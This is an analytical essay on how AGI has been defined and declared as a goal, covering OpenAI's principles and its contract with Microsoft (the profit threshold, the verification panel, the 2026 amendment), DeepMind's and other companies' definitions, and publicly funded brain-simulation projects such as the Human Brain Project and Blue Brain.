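AGI has also become less prominent in OpenAI's statements of principle. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It repeats the mission but does not define AGI, and it uses the term only twice, while the Charter, about half as long, uses it 12 times. Altman writes instead about putting "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible, and warns against a future in which a few companies control superintelligence. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summarizes the change as less about AGI and more about power.

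The new principles do not include the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival. Altman expected periods in which OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This collaboration could begin long before anyone was close to AGI and would involve more than one other project, but it would not require OpenAI to give up its own. Altman promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not mention the Charter or say whether its promise still applied.

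The mission itself has lasted better, and OpenAI (2026) repeated it in a public policy agenda on 3 June. Five days later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki listed three current goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". They also divided OpenAI's history into three phases, none of which starts with the arrival of AGI: research, products, and a new phase of making advanced AI abundant and affordable.

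By the Charter's definition, a "personal AGI" for everyone would mean giving each person systems that outperform people at most paid work. Altman and Pachocki reject a future in which AI automates everything, which they consider unfulfilling and dangerous. Their position is compatible with the Charter's definition, which concerns what AI can do, because people could still decide to keep some of the work for themselves. But once everyone had such a system, employers would have much less economic reason to leave that work to people.

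On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI laboratories to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

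Such a limit, like a definition of AGI, has to specify which people AI is being compared with. A limit measured against people with the latest AI tools would keep rising, while one measured against people without AI would restrict the laboratories much more.

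## AGI as a term in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

From 2019 until at least early 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The companies kept most of their contract private. Some of its terms are known from their announcements and lawsuit documents, and others only from journalists' reports of papers that neither company had released.

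### The 2019 agreement

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) thought that building a product to cover its costs would change its focus, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft (2019) called these "new AI technologies" in its press release, without limiting them to technologies that precede AGI. Even for pre-AGI technologies, OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to grant a licence, as Brockman told Fortune (2019), and it would refuse if a licence conflicted with its mission.

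The contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. The 36-page agreement became public in 2026 as an exhibit in a lawsuit against both companies by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. OpenAI's announcement described AGI differently, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one person. That is a much higher standard than the Charter's.

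This is the Charter's wording with "systems" changed to "a system". The drafters may not have meant anything by the change, but several specialised programs could together meet the Charter's definition, while the contract seems to require a single system to meet it alone. The Charter's other ambiguities remained in the contract.

OpenAI's board was to apply this definition. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said that the six directors of its nonprofit would determine when it had attained AGI, and that AGI was "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". This wording excludes the AGI system itself and leaves the licences for earlier technology in place, although later accounts sometimes describe Microsoft as losing all its rights once AGI was attained. Microsoft would still have lost access to the most valuable system, and probably to whatever came after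 it.

The technology writer M.G. Siegler says the board had to consult Microsoft before declaring AGI, but he still considers the arrangement a huge conflict of interest. By declaring AGI, OpenAI could keep its best technology for itself, and a vague definition would have made an early declaration easier to defend. But one argument for giving the board this power was that directors of a nonprofit had less reason than investors to put sales first. The clause was also meant to stop Microsoft from misusing AGI, according to a New York Times report cited by heise online. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power and further investment, so a declaration that Microsoft disputed could have seriously harmed OpenAI.

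Microsoft stood to lose the most if OpenAI's board declared that AGI had been reached. It had no vote on the board but did have some influence over who joined it. In November 2023 the directors fired Altman, and while negotiating his return he asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about candidates for a new board. Nadella objected to two of them because of their ties to competitors, and someone he had suggested later became a director. He testified in Musk's lawsuit that the board could have ignored his suggestions, GeekWire reported from the trial.

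### The $100 billion threshold

In December 2024 The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement had tied AGI to profit. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes the key passage. According to documents OpenAI had given to investors, it would achieve AGI only once its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have had to both outperform people at most commercially valuable work and be able to produce the returns.

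Court records suggest that the figure came from limits on early investors' returns. A January 2026 ruling in Musk's case, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, lists the most that Microsoft could receive from each of its main investments: $20 billion for 2019, $12 billion for 2021 and $60 billion for 2023. These add up to $92 billion, which would leave about $8 billion for other early investors. The ruling does not connect these limits with the definition of AGI, so the link is an inference.

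If the threshold did follow the limits, it would also have risen over time. The $60 billion limit was due to rise by 20% a year from January 2025. With compounding, it would have reached about $124 billion in 2028, raising Microsoft's total from $92 billion to about $156 billion. The same system might therefore have qualified as AGI in 2024 but not in 2028.

A profit figure is attractive because accountants can check it by adding up what a company has earned, without deciding which humans a machine should outperform. But the passage Willison quotes refers to the *ability* to generate profits, and an audit can't establish what a system will earn in future. Someone would have to forecast prices, costs and competition, and OpenAI would have had a reason to make an optimistic forecast and Microsoft a cautious one.

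heise online describes the condition as $100 billion in profit that a model actually generates. That version would be much easier to audit, but it would have put AGI many years away. OpenAI expected to lose around $5 billion in 2024 and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

Neither version measures generality. A narrow system that designed a few very profitable drugs could reach $100 billion, while a general one might never do so if OpenAI sold it at cost or if competitors with equally good systems drove prices down. Unless the contract set a time limit, a business that made $10 billion a year would also reach the total in ten years without improving its products.

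If the profit condition was an addition to the definition, as The Decoder describes it, a narrow system that met it would still have failed the other half of the definition, so the condition could only delay a finding of AGI. It makes most sense as protection for investors, because OpenAI could not have withheld its best technology from Microsoft until its systems could generate the profits that early investors could claim.

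The clause still made it harder to raise money. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing whether to remove it, since Microsoft and other large companies might hesitate to pay for technology they could lose. OpenAI wanted data centres that could cost at least $100 billion, several times the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had invested. According to Data Center Dynamics, Altman said at a conference that the founders had had "no idea" how much capital they would need and would have chosen a different structure if they had known.

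### An expert panel

Microsoft had a strong position when the companies renegotiated in 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, and a large funding round led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank depended on the change. GeekWire found in the court documents that the 2019 partnership agreement let Microsoft veto changes to OpenAI's structure.

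In the deal they announced on 28 October 2025, OpenAI kept the right to declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft also had less to lose from one. OpenAI (2025) listed the main terms:

- Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
- Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop its systems, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
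- Its exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to host the interface through which developers use OpenAI's models, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, though it would spread the payments over a longer period.

"Research" included models that OpenAI kept for internal use. After verification, Microsoft could therefore have kept selling the models that OpenAI released, but might have lost access to OpenAI's unreleased models and the methods behind the next generation. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, which the companies set well above what leading models then required.

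OpenAI still had much to gain from declaring AGI, since verification would end the revenue share. Microsoft now owned about 27% of OpenAI, so for every dollar that OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would lose a dollar of income while its stake gained perhaps 27 cents in value. Other things being equal, Microsoft would still have preferred a late verification to an early one.

The panel prevented OpenAI from deciding alone that it had reached AGI, but it could act only if OpenAI declared that it had, however capable the models became.

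Independent experts also need a criterion. If the contract still used the 2019 wording, they would have had to decide how to measure "most economically valuable work". Given the same test results, an honest panel that counted tasks might verify a declaration that an equally honest panel counting wages would reject. Without a criterion agreed in advance, the choice of panel members could decide the outcome.

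The companies did not publish the panel's members, its criteria or the definition it would apply, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out. The announcement contains no definition of AGI, so TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* went too far in suggesting that the deal helped to "cement the definition of AGI". Altman and Nadella did not offer a shared definition when they discussed the deal on a podcast either. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, according to The Decoder.

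On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, it issued a joint statement with Microsoft saying that the terms between the two companies had not changed. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had arrived remained the same, but again did not give the definition.

Either the 2019 wording or the reported profit threshold could be the contract's definition of AGI, but the October deal had removed the limits on Microsoft's returns. If the contract set the threshold at the most that early investors could earn, rather than at a fixed sum, that maximum no longer existed. The companies may have dropped the threshold by then or replaced it with a fixed sum.

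### The April 2026 amendment

The companies amended the agreement again two months after saying that nothing had changed. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but with a cap on the total. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive.

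| Microsoft's rights | October 2025 terms, before AGI | October 2025 terms, after AGI | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Exclusive licence | Licence through 2032, no longer exclusive | Non-exclusive licence through 2032 |
| Research methods | Access through 2030 at the latest | No access | Not mentioned |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Yes | Ends | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
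| Exclusive hosting of OpenAI's developer interface | Yes | Ends | None |

The amendment immediately gave OpenAI some of what it would otherwise have gained only at AGI, including the freedom to sell all its products through any cloud provider. In return, a panel's decision could no longer end Microsoft's revenue share early. The amendment also limited OpenAI's risk, because under the October terms the revenue share had no published end date if AGI never came. The companies did not disclose the cap, but The Information reported that it was $38 billion, according to GeekWire.

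Willison and Field, the latter in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, both inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was dead. The published terms strongly support them on payments and on the licence for models and products, neither of which now depends on AGI. But the announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. It also leaves out Microsoft's rights to research methods, which under the October terms would have ended when the panel verified AGI. The unpublished contract could still contain that provision, although the companies said they were simplifying their agreement, and keeping a panel for this one purpose would seem inconsistent with that.

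Brockman said on 3 September 2026 that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch*. A year earlier, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from future models. Under the October 2025 terms, the declaration would have gone to the panel, whose decision could have affected the revenue share. By September 2026, OpenAI owed Microsoft the same payments whether or not it had reached AGI.

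## DeepMind and the other company laboratories

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, five years before OpenAI began. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $650 million. A company page reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Welcome to DeepMind* gave its mission as "to solve intelligence, to advance science and benefit humanity". A bolder version, "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else", comes from a 2016 profile of Hassabis in *The Observer*, according to the EA Forum.

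In both versions, the aim is to solve intelligence and the purpose is to advance science, benefit humanity or solve everything else. "Solve" is ambiguous, because a laboratory could explain how the brain produces intelligence without building an intelligent machine, or train such a machine without understanding why it worked. On the same page, DeepMind made clear that it meant to build something, and described AGI as "a more general and capable problem-solving system".

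Unlike OpenAI's Charter, this description does not mention people or paid work. It also does not specify what the system must be more general and capable than. If the comparison is with existing AI, almost any successful research would qualify. Fitzgerald and colleagues' 2020 survey quotes a more ambitious statement, in which DeepMind sought AI that could learn to solve "any complex problem" without being taught how, a standard that no person meets.

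DeepMind's aim differs from OpenAI's mainly in its emphasis on learning. A collection of specialised programs could meet OpenAI's definition even if none of them had learned to solve problems for itself. DeepMind's aim resembles universal intelligence, the measure that Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed before DeepMind existed. By 2020 Hutter was working at DeepMind while on leave from his university.

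DeepMind's best-known systems around 2020 were mostly much narrower than the AGI it aimed to build. Google DeepMind describes AlphaZero and MuZero, the successors to its Go-playing program AlphaGo, as "increasingly general" because they could handle many games and some practical problems. But AlphaStar, which beat a top professional in 2019, played only the video game *StarCraft II*, and AlphaFold, launched in 2020, predicted the shapes of proteins. A company with no interest in AGI might have built either, so the evidence that DeepMind was aiming for AGI came largely from its own statements.

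Fitzgerald and colleagues classed DeepMind's purpose as humanitarian because it hoped AI would help with problems such as climate change and healthcare, though they acknowledged that concern about the climate could also be ecocentric. In the same entry, they quoted DeepMind's wish to use its technologies for "scientific discovery", which seems to fit their intellectual category too. They put GoodAI, which wanted to help humanity and understand the universe, in both categories.

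### DeepMind's later definitions

In an interview republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*, Legg said that progress toward AGI is hard to measure because AGI is general by definition, and a test for one specific ability is much easier to construct.

DeepMind needed a more exact definition to plan for the dangers of AGI. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how the company hopes to prevent AI from seriously harming humanity. They chose to prepare for "Exceptional AGI", the fourth level of a scale published in 2023. To reach this level, an AI must do at least as well as 99% of skilled adults on "a wide range" of tasks, not counting physical ones.

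This definition specifies a population and a percentile, and it excludes physical work. It does not require the tasks to have economic value, and it sets no limit on cost. Its weak point is "a wide range", which could mean 50 kinds of task or nearly all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition sets a lower standard of skill, but requires a system to reach it in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that was outstanding in half of those occupations and poor in the rest would not meet the institute's definition but might meet DeepMind's.

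Exceptional AGI is the fourth level of a scale, so a system can also count as AGI at a lower level. Shah and colleagues use the definition to set the scope of their safety work rather than to mark when AGI arrives. They see no fundamental obstacle to AI surpassing the human level, and find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. They leave the new risks of superintelligence for later work because they assume AI will improve without very large sudden jumps. Researchers could then prepare for the next few steps and revise their plans afterward.

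The boundary between AGI and superintelligence may be hard to draw in practice. Shah and colleagues point out that AI with only current human abilities could achieve things people cannot if its developers ran it at much larger scale and speed. A percentile compares a machine with one person on one task at a time, so it does not measure what a million copies could do together.

Legg has since described a much lower standard. StationLM's *Google DeepMind*, a summary of a December 2025 episode of the company's podcast, quotes his definition of "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". The Decoder reports that he distinguishes this from "full AGI", which would cover the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. He places artificial superintelligence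 after full AGI. He gives minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years later.

He also proposes a two-stage test. A system would first have to pass a broad set of tests covering typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people would then spend months looking for weaknesses, and the system would pass if they found none. The second stage makes it harder for developers to succeed by training a system for a published list of tasks. But the result would depend on how skilled the teams were and how long they searched. The teams would also have to ignore weaknesses that people share, such as forgetting a long number after hearing it once.

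Under these definitions, a system could be an Exceptional AGI without being a minimal AGI. For example, a system that outperforms 99% of skilled adults at law, mathematics, programming and dozens of other subjects might be exceptional on a wide range of tasks, but still fail Legg's test because it cannot reliably count the people in a photograph, which a child can do.

Hassabis seems to require more than the minimum. He has said that an AGI should perform consistently across all cognitive tasks, and that he always regarded its ability to invent its own hypotheses as a benchmark. If he means the kind of hypotheses that scientists propose, his standard is closer to Legg's full AGI, because most people never propose an important scientific hypothesis. The two founders could therefore agree about what a system can do but disagree about whether it is AGI.

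On 16 September 2026, Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute to study the effects of AGI (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). Its founders, Legg, Hassabis and Google's James Manyika, introduce it with the words "As we near AGI". *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 that draws on a *Financial Times* interview with Legg, gives DeepMind's definition of AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. This sounds more like full AGI than minimal AGI, since human brains have produced new theories and symphonies.

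In the interview, Legg kept to his 2028 forecast and thought it was too early to announce AGI. He also doubted that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, met the company's definition. 凤凰网科技 paraphrases that definition as the ability to do most economically valuable *cognitive* work. The word "cognitive" is not in the Charter, and adding it makes the definition easier to meet because it excludes physical jobs.

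### What other companies declared in 2020

Most of the other well-known companies in the 2020 survey were less explicit than DeepMind about pursuing AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues classified all nine projects in this table as AGI projects, but the projects' entries show that only some had used the term.

| Project | What it said it was building | Did it use "AGI"? |
|---|---|---|
| CommAI (Facebook) | "general-purpose artificial agents" | No |
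| Microsoft Research AI | "a more general, flexible artificial intelligence" | No |
| Vicarious | AI for increasingly general tasks, and eventually AGI | Yes |
| GoodAI | "safe general artificial intelligence" | In a different word order |
| NNAISENSE | Neural networks for industry | In a job title |
| HTM (Numenta) | "general intelligence", based on neuroscience | No |
| SingularityNET | An open market for AI programs, leading to AGI | Yes |
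| Baidu Research | AGI, as of 2018 | Yes, in 2018 |
| Tencent AI Lab | AI for games, social networks and online platforms | When discussing one game-playing program |

None of the nine defined AGI in the statements the survey quotes. Vicarious, a San Francisco company founded in 2010, came closest to describing a path to it. The company planned to "automate more and more general tasks until we reach artificial general intelligence", starting with robots. Its co-founder Scott Phoenix expected this to create "plenty of value" along the way, so the company could sell narrower products without giving up its aim. He also called AGI "virtually the last invention humankind will ever make", which echoes I. J. Good's description of the ultraintelligent machine.

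GoodAI, in Prague, was just as direct. Its founder, the computer game entrepreneur Marek Rosa, said he had wanted to create general AI since he was 15. The company hoped to develop it safely and "as fast as possible", but insisted that this was "not a race". Those statements are compatible if the company was hurrying to bring the benefits sooner, though a rival laboratory might find that hard to distinguish from racing.

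Ben Goertzel's SingularityNET, launched in 2017, was building a decentralised market in which AI programs from different developers could work together. It hoped that they would "ultimately generate coordinated artificial general intelligence". On this less common view of AGI, the general intelligence would belong to the network rather than to any program in it. Such a network could fit the definition in OpenAI's Charter, but it could meet the criteria in the Metaculus questions only if a market counted as a single system.

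Facebook, Microsoft and Numenta described something similar to AGI without using the term. Facebook's CommAI project was developing general-purpose agents to help people "in their daily endeavours", and GoodAI used CommAI in a competition called the General AI Challenge. Facebook's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, objects to the term, which gave the company a reason to avoid it. Numenta, founded by Jeff Hawkins, based its HTM work on a theory of the human neocortex and called neuroscience "the fastest path to creating general intelligence".

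Microsoft Research AI brought together more than 100 researchers in 2017 to study the basic principles of intelligence, including human intelligence, and use them to build more general AI. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that much of its work was not specifically about AGI. Maluuba, which Microsoft acquired in 2017, had a more explicit aim. Its stated vision was "to solve artificial general intelligence by creating literate machines". After the acquisition, Maluuba became part of Microsoft's research team in Montréal. By 2020, AGI was no longer explicitly declared as a goal there, although some of the people and ideas may have remained.

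The evidence for the two Chinese companies is weaker. Baidu Research claimed to be working on AGI in 2018, but by 2020 AGI no longer seemed to be a major theme. One of its programs could understand kinds of sentences it had not seen in training, which is a limited form of generality. Tencent's laboratory did not list AGI among its research interests, but Tencent said that Juewu, a program that beat top players of the game *Honor of Kings* in 2019, would help it advance towards AGI.

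NNAISENSE is the most doubtful case. The Swiss company said it was formed to build "large-scale neural network solutions for industrial process inspection, modeling, and control", which describes narrow AI. But one of its co-founders, Bas Steunebrink, had the title Director of Artificial General Intelligence. Another, Jürgen Schmidhuber, wrote on his website that since the age of about 15 his main goal had been to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire. Fitzgerald and colleagues required deep-learning groups to have explicitly stated that they were trying to build AGI, but they quote no such statement from NNAISENSE. They seem to have relied on the job title and the founders' other work, or to have considered the company's methods broader than deep learning.

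They were stricter with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning. They counted Uber AI Labs, which grew out of a company based on his ideas for AGI, although the entry quotes no statement by Uber that it was trying to build AGI. They left out his later company, Robust AI, because it was "not explicitly AGI", even though it was building a general "cognitive engine" for robots.

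### Large companies with no declared AGI aim

Fitzgerald and colleagues searched carefully for AGI projects at seven other large technology companies and found none:

- Alibaba had five AI laboratories, which worked on cities, speech, vision, language and decision-making. The researchers judged all five to be narrow.
- Amazon had an AI group in its cloud-computing division. It had donated computing resources to OpenAI but did not appear to work on AGI itself.
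- Apple had an AI group and had bought several narrow AI companies.
- Intel wrote in 2017 that there was "still a long way to go" before general AI became a reality. It made Loihi, a brain-inspired chip that might be useful for AGI, but the researchers did not count hardware.
- Salesforce used AI in its customer-service software.
- Sony wanted its AI research to "help unleash human imagination and creativity".
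- Twitter had an AI group called Cortex and used IBM's Watson to help remove abusive messages.

The finding is more reliable for some of these companies than for others. Apple is known for secrecy, and Fitzgerald and colleagues allow that it might have been working on AGI privately. Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, reportedly wanted to build AGI, but they found no sign that the company was doing so. They therefore treated his ambition as personal. That seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with the weight they gave individuals at NNAISENSE.

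They excluded Google Brain for a different reason. Its researchers had collaborated with DeepMind on AGI, but the group worked mainly on machine learning, and Fitzgerald and colleagues considered it "not sufficiently focused on AGI". One could say the same of Microsoft Research AI, much of whose work was also unrelated to AGI. The main difference in the entries is that Microsoft had publicly stated the aim of making AI more general, and a similar statement from Google Brain might have made it the survey's 73rd project without any change in its research.

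In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind, which had declared AGI as an aim, with Google Brain, which had not, to form Google DeepMind. Outsiders can no longer separate the two laboratories.

### How declarations changed after 2020

Two of the seven companies have since adopted the term. In February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that pursuing AGI was the company's main goal. That September he described AGI as a system with general human-level cognition and called it a starting point on the way to superintelligence. His definition compares AGI with people but does not specify which people or how many tasks.

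Amazon named a research organisation AGI in 2023, and in December 2024 it announced an AGI laboratory in San Francisco. It said the laboratory would develop agents that could act in the digital and physical worlds and carry out complex tasks with computers and web browsers. Amazon did not say how capable an agent would have to be to count as AGI. The 2020 researchers would probably have counted both companies based on these statements.

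Newer companies have declared the aim from the start. When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said it would build a good AGI to understand the universe. The following year he forecast when AGI would arrive if defined as AI smarter than the smartest human, a far higher standard than Legg's minimal AGI. DeepSeek, a Chinese company also founded in 2023, says it wants to unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity. That slogan does not define AGI or make clear whether the company hopes to understand it, build it or both.

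Meta, formerly Facebook, changed its stated goal from general intelligence to superintelligence. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company's long-term goal was to build general intelligence, though he said he had no short definition of it and considered breadth the important part. By July 2025 he was promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone, which he described as AI that would help people pursue their own goals. He did not specify how capable it would have to be.

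Microsoft made a similar change under Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, who now runs its AI division. In November 2025 he announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people. He favoured systems designed for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, over unbounded, highly autonomous ones. A superintelligent system that worked only in medicine would be narrow AI, so Microsoft could achieve part of this aim without building AGI.

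Anthropic, founded in 2021, has given the most detailed definition of any of these companies, but for "powerful AI" rather than AGI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used that term in an October 2024 essay because he considers "AGI" imprecise and weighed down by science fiction. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It could use a computer in all the ways a person working remotely can and, without constant supervision, complete tasks that take days or weeks. It would not need a body, but could control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developers could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

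Amodei therefore specifies which humans the AI is compared with, how autonomous it is and the scale at which it operates, which most definitions of AGI leave open. His standard is also much higher than most. An AI that could do everything an ordinary office worker does might count as AGI for Legg but would fall well short of what Amodei calls powerful AI.

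## Publicly funded and university projects

Many of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey depended on governments or universities rather than companies. A project can be public because it belongs to a government body, because a government pays for it, or, in a looser sense, because university researchers run it and choose what to study. Many projects are public in more than one way.

Only three of the projects were even partly inside a government body. The Chinese Academy of Sciences ran two, and the third, FLOWERS, was a French robotics project shared by a state research institute and a public college. But Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that governments funded many others. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project received public money for advancing medicine, Baidu for economic development, and Soar and Cyc for military technology.

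The survey found no project inside a government body that was more than medium-sized. Fitzgerald and colleagues took this to suggest that no government was aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. However, two of the four largest projects on the list, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, were publicly funded. Both tried to simulate brains, so they affect the conclusion only if simulating a brain is a way of pursuing AGI.

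### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to September 2023 and involved about 500 scientists. It was one of two long-term research programmes that began receiving European funds in 2013 and were supposed to boost industry. Its backers promised €1 billion, but it received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023), first published by *Nature*. The project included 155 institutions from 19 countries (Helmholtz's *Human Brain Project celebrates successful completion* (2023)).

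Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who founded the project, said it would be able to reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. Such a simulation represents individual neurons and the synapses that connect them, and calculates how signals travel through the network. Many neuroscientists were sceptical. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not involved, thinks the project might not have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

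In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the project's executive committee cut much of its research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and language, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter that called the project poorly managed and urged the European Commission to reconsider its purpose. A committee of independent specialists recommended restoring cognitive neuroscience, and in February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger one.

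This dispute also affects how close the project was to AGI research, because Markram's committee cut the research on thinking itself. If copying a brain's cells is enough to reproduce its abilities, a simulation could be intelligent without anyone understanding how. But if the simulation failed to think, researchers who had studied only cells would struggle to tell what was missing.

The project never simulated a whole human brain. Its researchers mapped around 200 brain regions in three dimensions. They also built a detailed map of CA1, an area important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, about 17,000 times as many.

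In medicine, brain simulation came to have a much more modest aim. Viktor Jirsa, a neuroscientist at Aix-Marseille University, and his colleagues combine a patient's brain scans with a mathematical model to make a "digital twin". Their trial, which recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals, tests whether these models can help find where epileptic seizures start and make surgery more successful. The models don't need to be able to see, remember or decide anything for this purpose.

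Opinions of the project differ. Yves Frégnac, a cognitive scientist who was a member of it, was disappointed by how little it had explained about the brain. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," he said. The ten-year assessment *Human Brain Project*, which considers innovation in neurotechnology and lists related patents and companies, calls the project one of the EU's most groundbreaking research initiatives. EBRAINS, the research platform that the project left behind, welcomes that verdict in its *Independent expert report*, but it has an interest in a good one. An attempt to build AGI would instead need to be judged by what the resulting system could do.

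None of the project's own statements in the 2020 survey mentions AGI. Its closest work to AGI research was on computers modelled on the brain and on neural networks that could control robots or smartphones. AGI would not be the project's aim even if other people used that work to build it.

### Blue Brain

Markram had started Blue Brain in 2005 at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. The Swiss government funded it, and more than 350 people worked on it over the years, according to the Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources*. The project began with a small column of a rat's neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, and reached that first goal in 2006. By 2020 it was working on the whole mouse brain.

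To build such a model, the researchers first set the size and shape of every brain region. They then filled each region with neurons and supporting cells in the appropriate proportions and densities, as the Blue Brain Project explains on its website. They also had to connect the neurons and give them realistic electrical behaviour.

The finished model was supposed to combine "what we know and can infer today" (Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*). Researchers measured tissue samples and used general rules to fill in the rest, rather than scanning one particular mouse. This produces a plausible mouse brain, but presumably without any of the memories or habits that a real mouse has acquired.

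When Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, it had modelled 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses. That is about as many neurons as a mouse has, and less than a thousandth of the human number. The project described its mission as accomplished, meaning it had overcome most of the major obstacles to reconstructing mouse brains semi-automatically. This claim is about building models, and a model could have the right anatomy without behaving like a mouse. One test would be to connect it to a simulated body and see whether it could learn a maze.

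Blue Brain presented simulation as a way to understand the brain, alongside experiments and theory. Its statements in the survey also mention uses in computing, robotics and medicine, but not AGI. Even a fully successful simulation of a mouse brain would have fallen short of most definitions of AGI, because a mouse can't do most of the cognitive tasks that people can. A mouse does have some general intelligence in Goertzel's sense, since it pursues varied goals in varied surroundings.

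### How brain simulations affect the count

A finished emulation of a human brain can reasonably count as AGI, but the Human Brain Project never came close to producing one, and by 2020 Blue Brain was working on mouse brains.

Leaving both out reduces the total only from 72 to 70, but it makes OpenAI and DeepMind the only large AGI projects. The remaining university and government projects were all medium-sized or smaller, with medium meaning roughly 15 to 30 full-time staff. The number of countries also falls from 37 to 31, because Denmark, Greece, Hungary, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain were listed only as partners in the Human Brain Project.

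A survey about risk could still reasonably include brain simulations. If a sufficiently detailed simulation turned out to think, it would matter little that its makers had described their work as neuroscience. But neither project belongs in a count of those that had declared AGI as their aim.

The survey excluded Japan's Brain/MINDS and the US BRAIN Initiative because both did basic neuroscience. The US programme develops tools to catalogue, monitor and measure the brain, while Brain/MINDS studies the brains of non-human primates and the neural networks involved in brain disorders.

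Fitzgerald and colleagues seem to have chosen which projects to include by whether they try to build a working copy of a brain in software. This rule is workable, but it separates projects by method rather than by aim. Blue Brain also wanted to understand the brain and help medicine, so its aims were not very different from those of the two excluded programmes.

### Two projects at the Chinese Academy of Sciences

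Only the China Brain Project and the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence were wholly inside a government. The Chinese Academy of Sciences ran both, and although it is a state institution, the survey describes it as heavily academic.

The China Brain Project combined neuroscience, medicine and brain-inspired computing. Its leader, Mu-Ming Poo, thought that learning from how the brain processes information was a promising way to build "stronger and more general machine intelligence". He planned to develop robots as a platform for this work, and also hoped to reduce the burden of brain disorders. The project differed from the American and Japanese programmes that the survey left out mainly in its plans for machine intelligence.

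It is also unclear how much of the project existed in 2020. By July 2016, the academy had announced that the project would launch soon, but Fitzgerald and colleagues could not find a website for it in September 2020 and rated it as small. Scientific American gives 2021 as the year it started, which would mean the survey counted a project that was still largely a plan.

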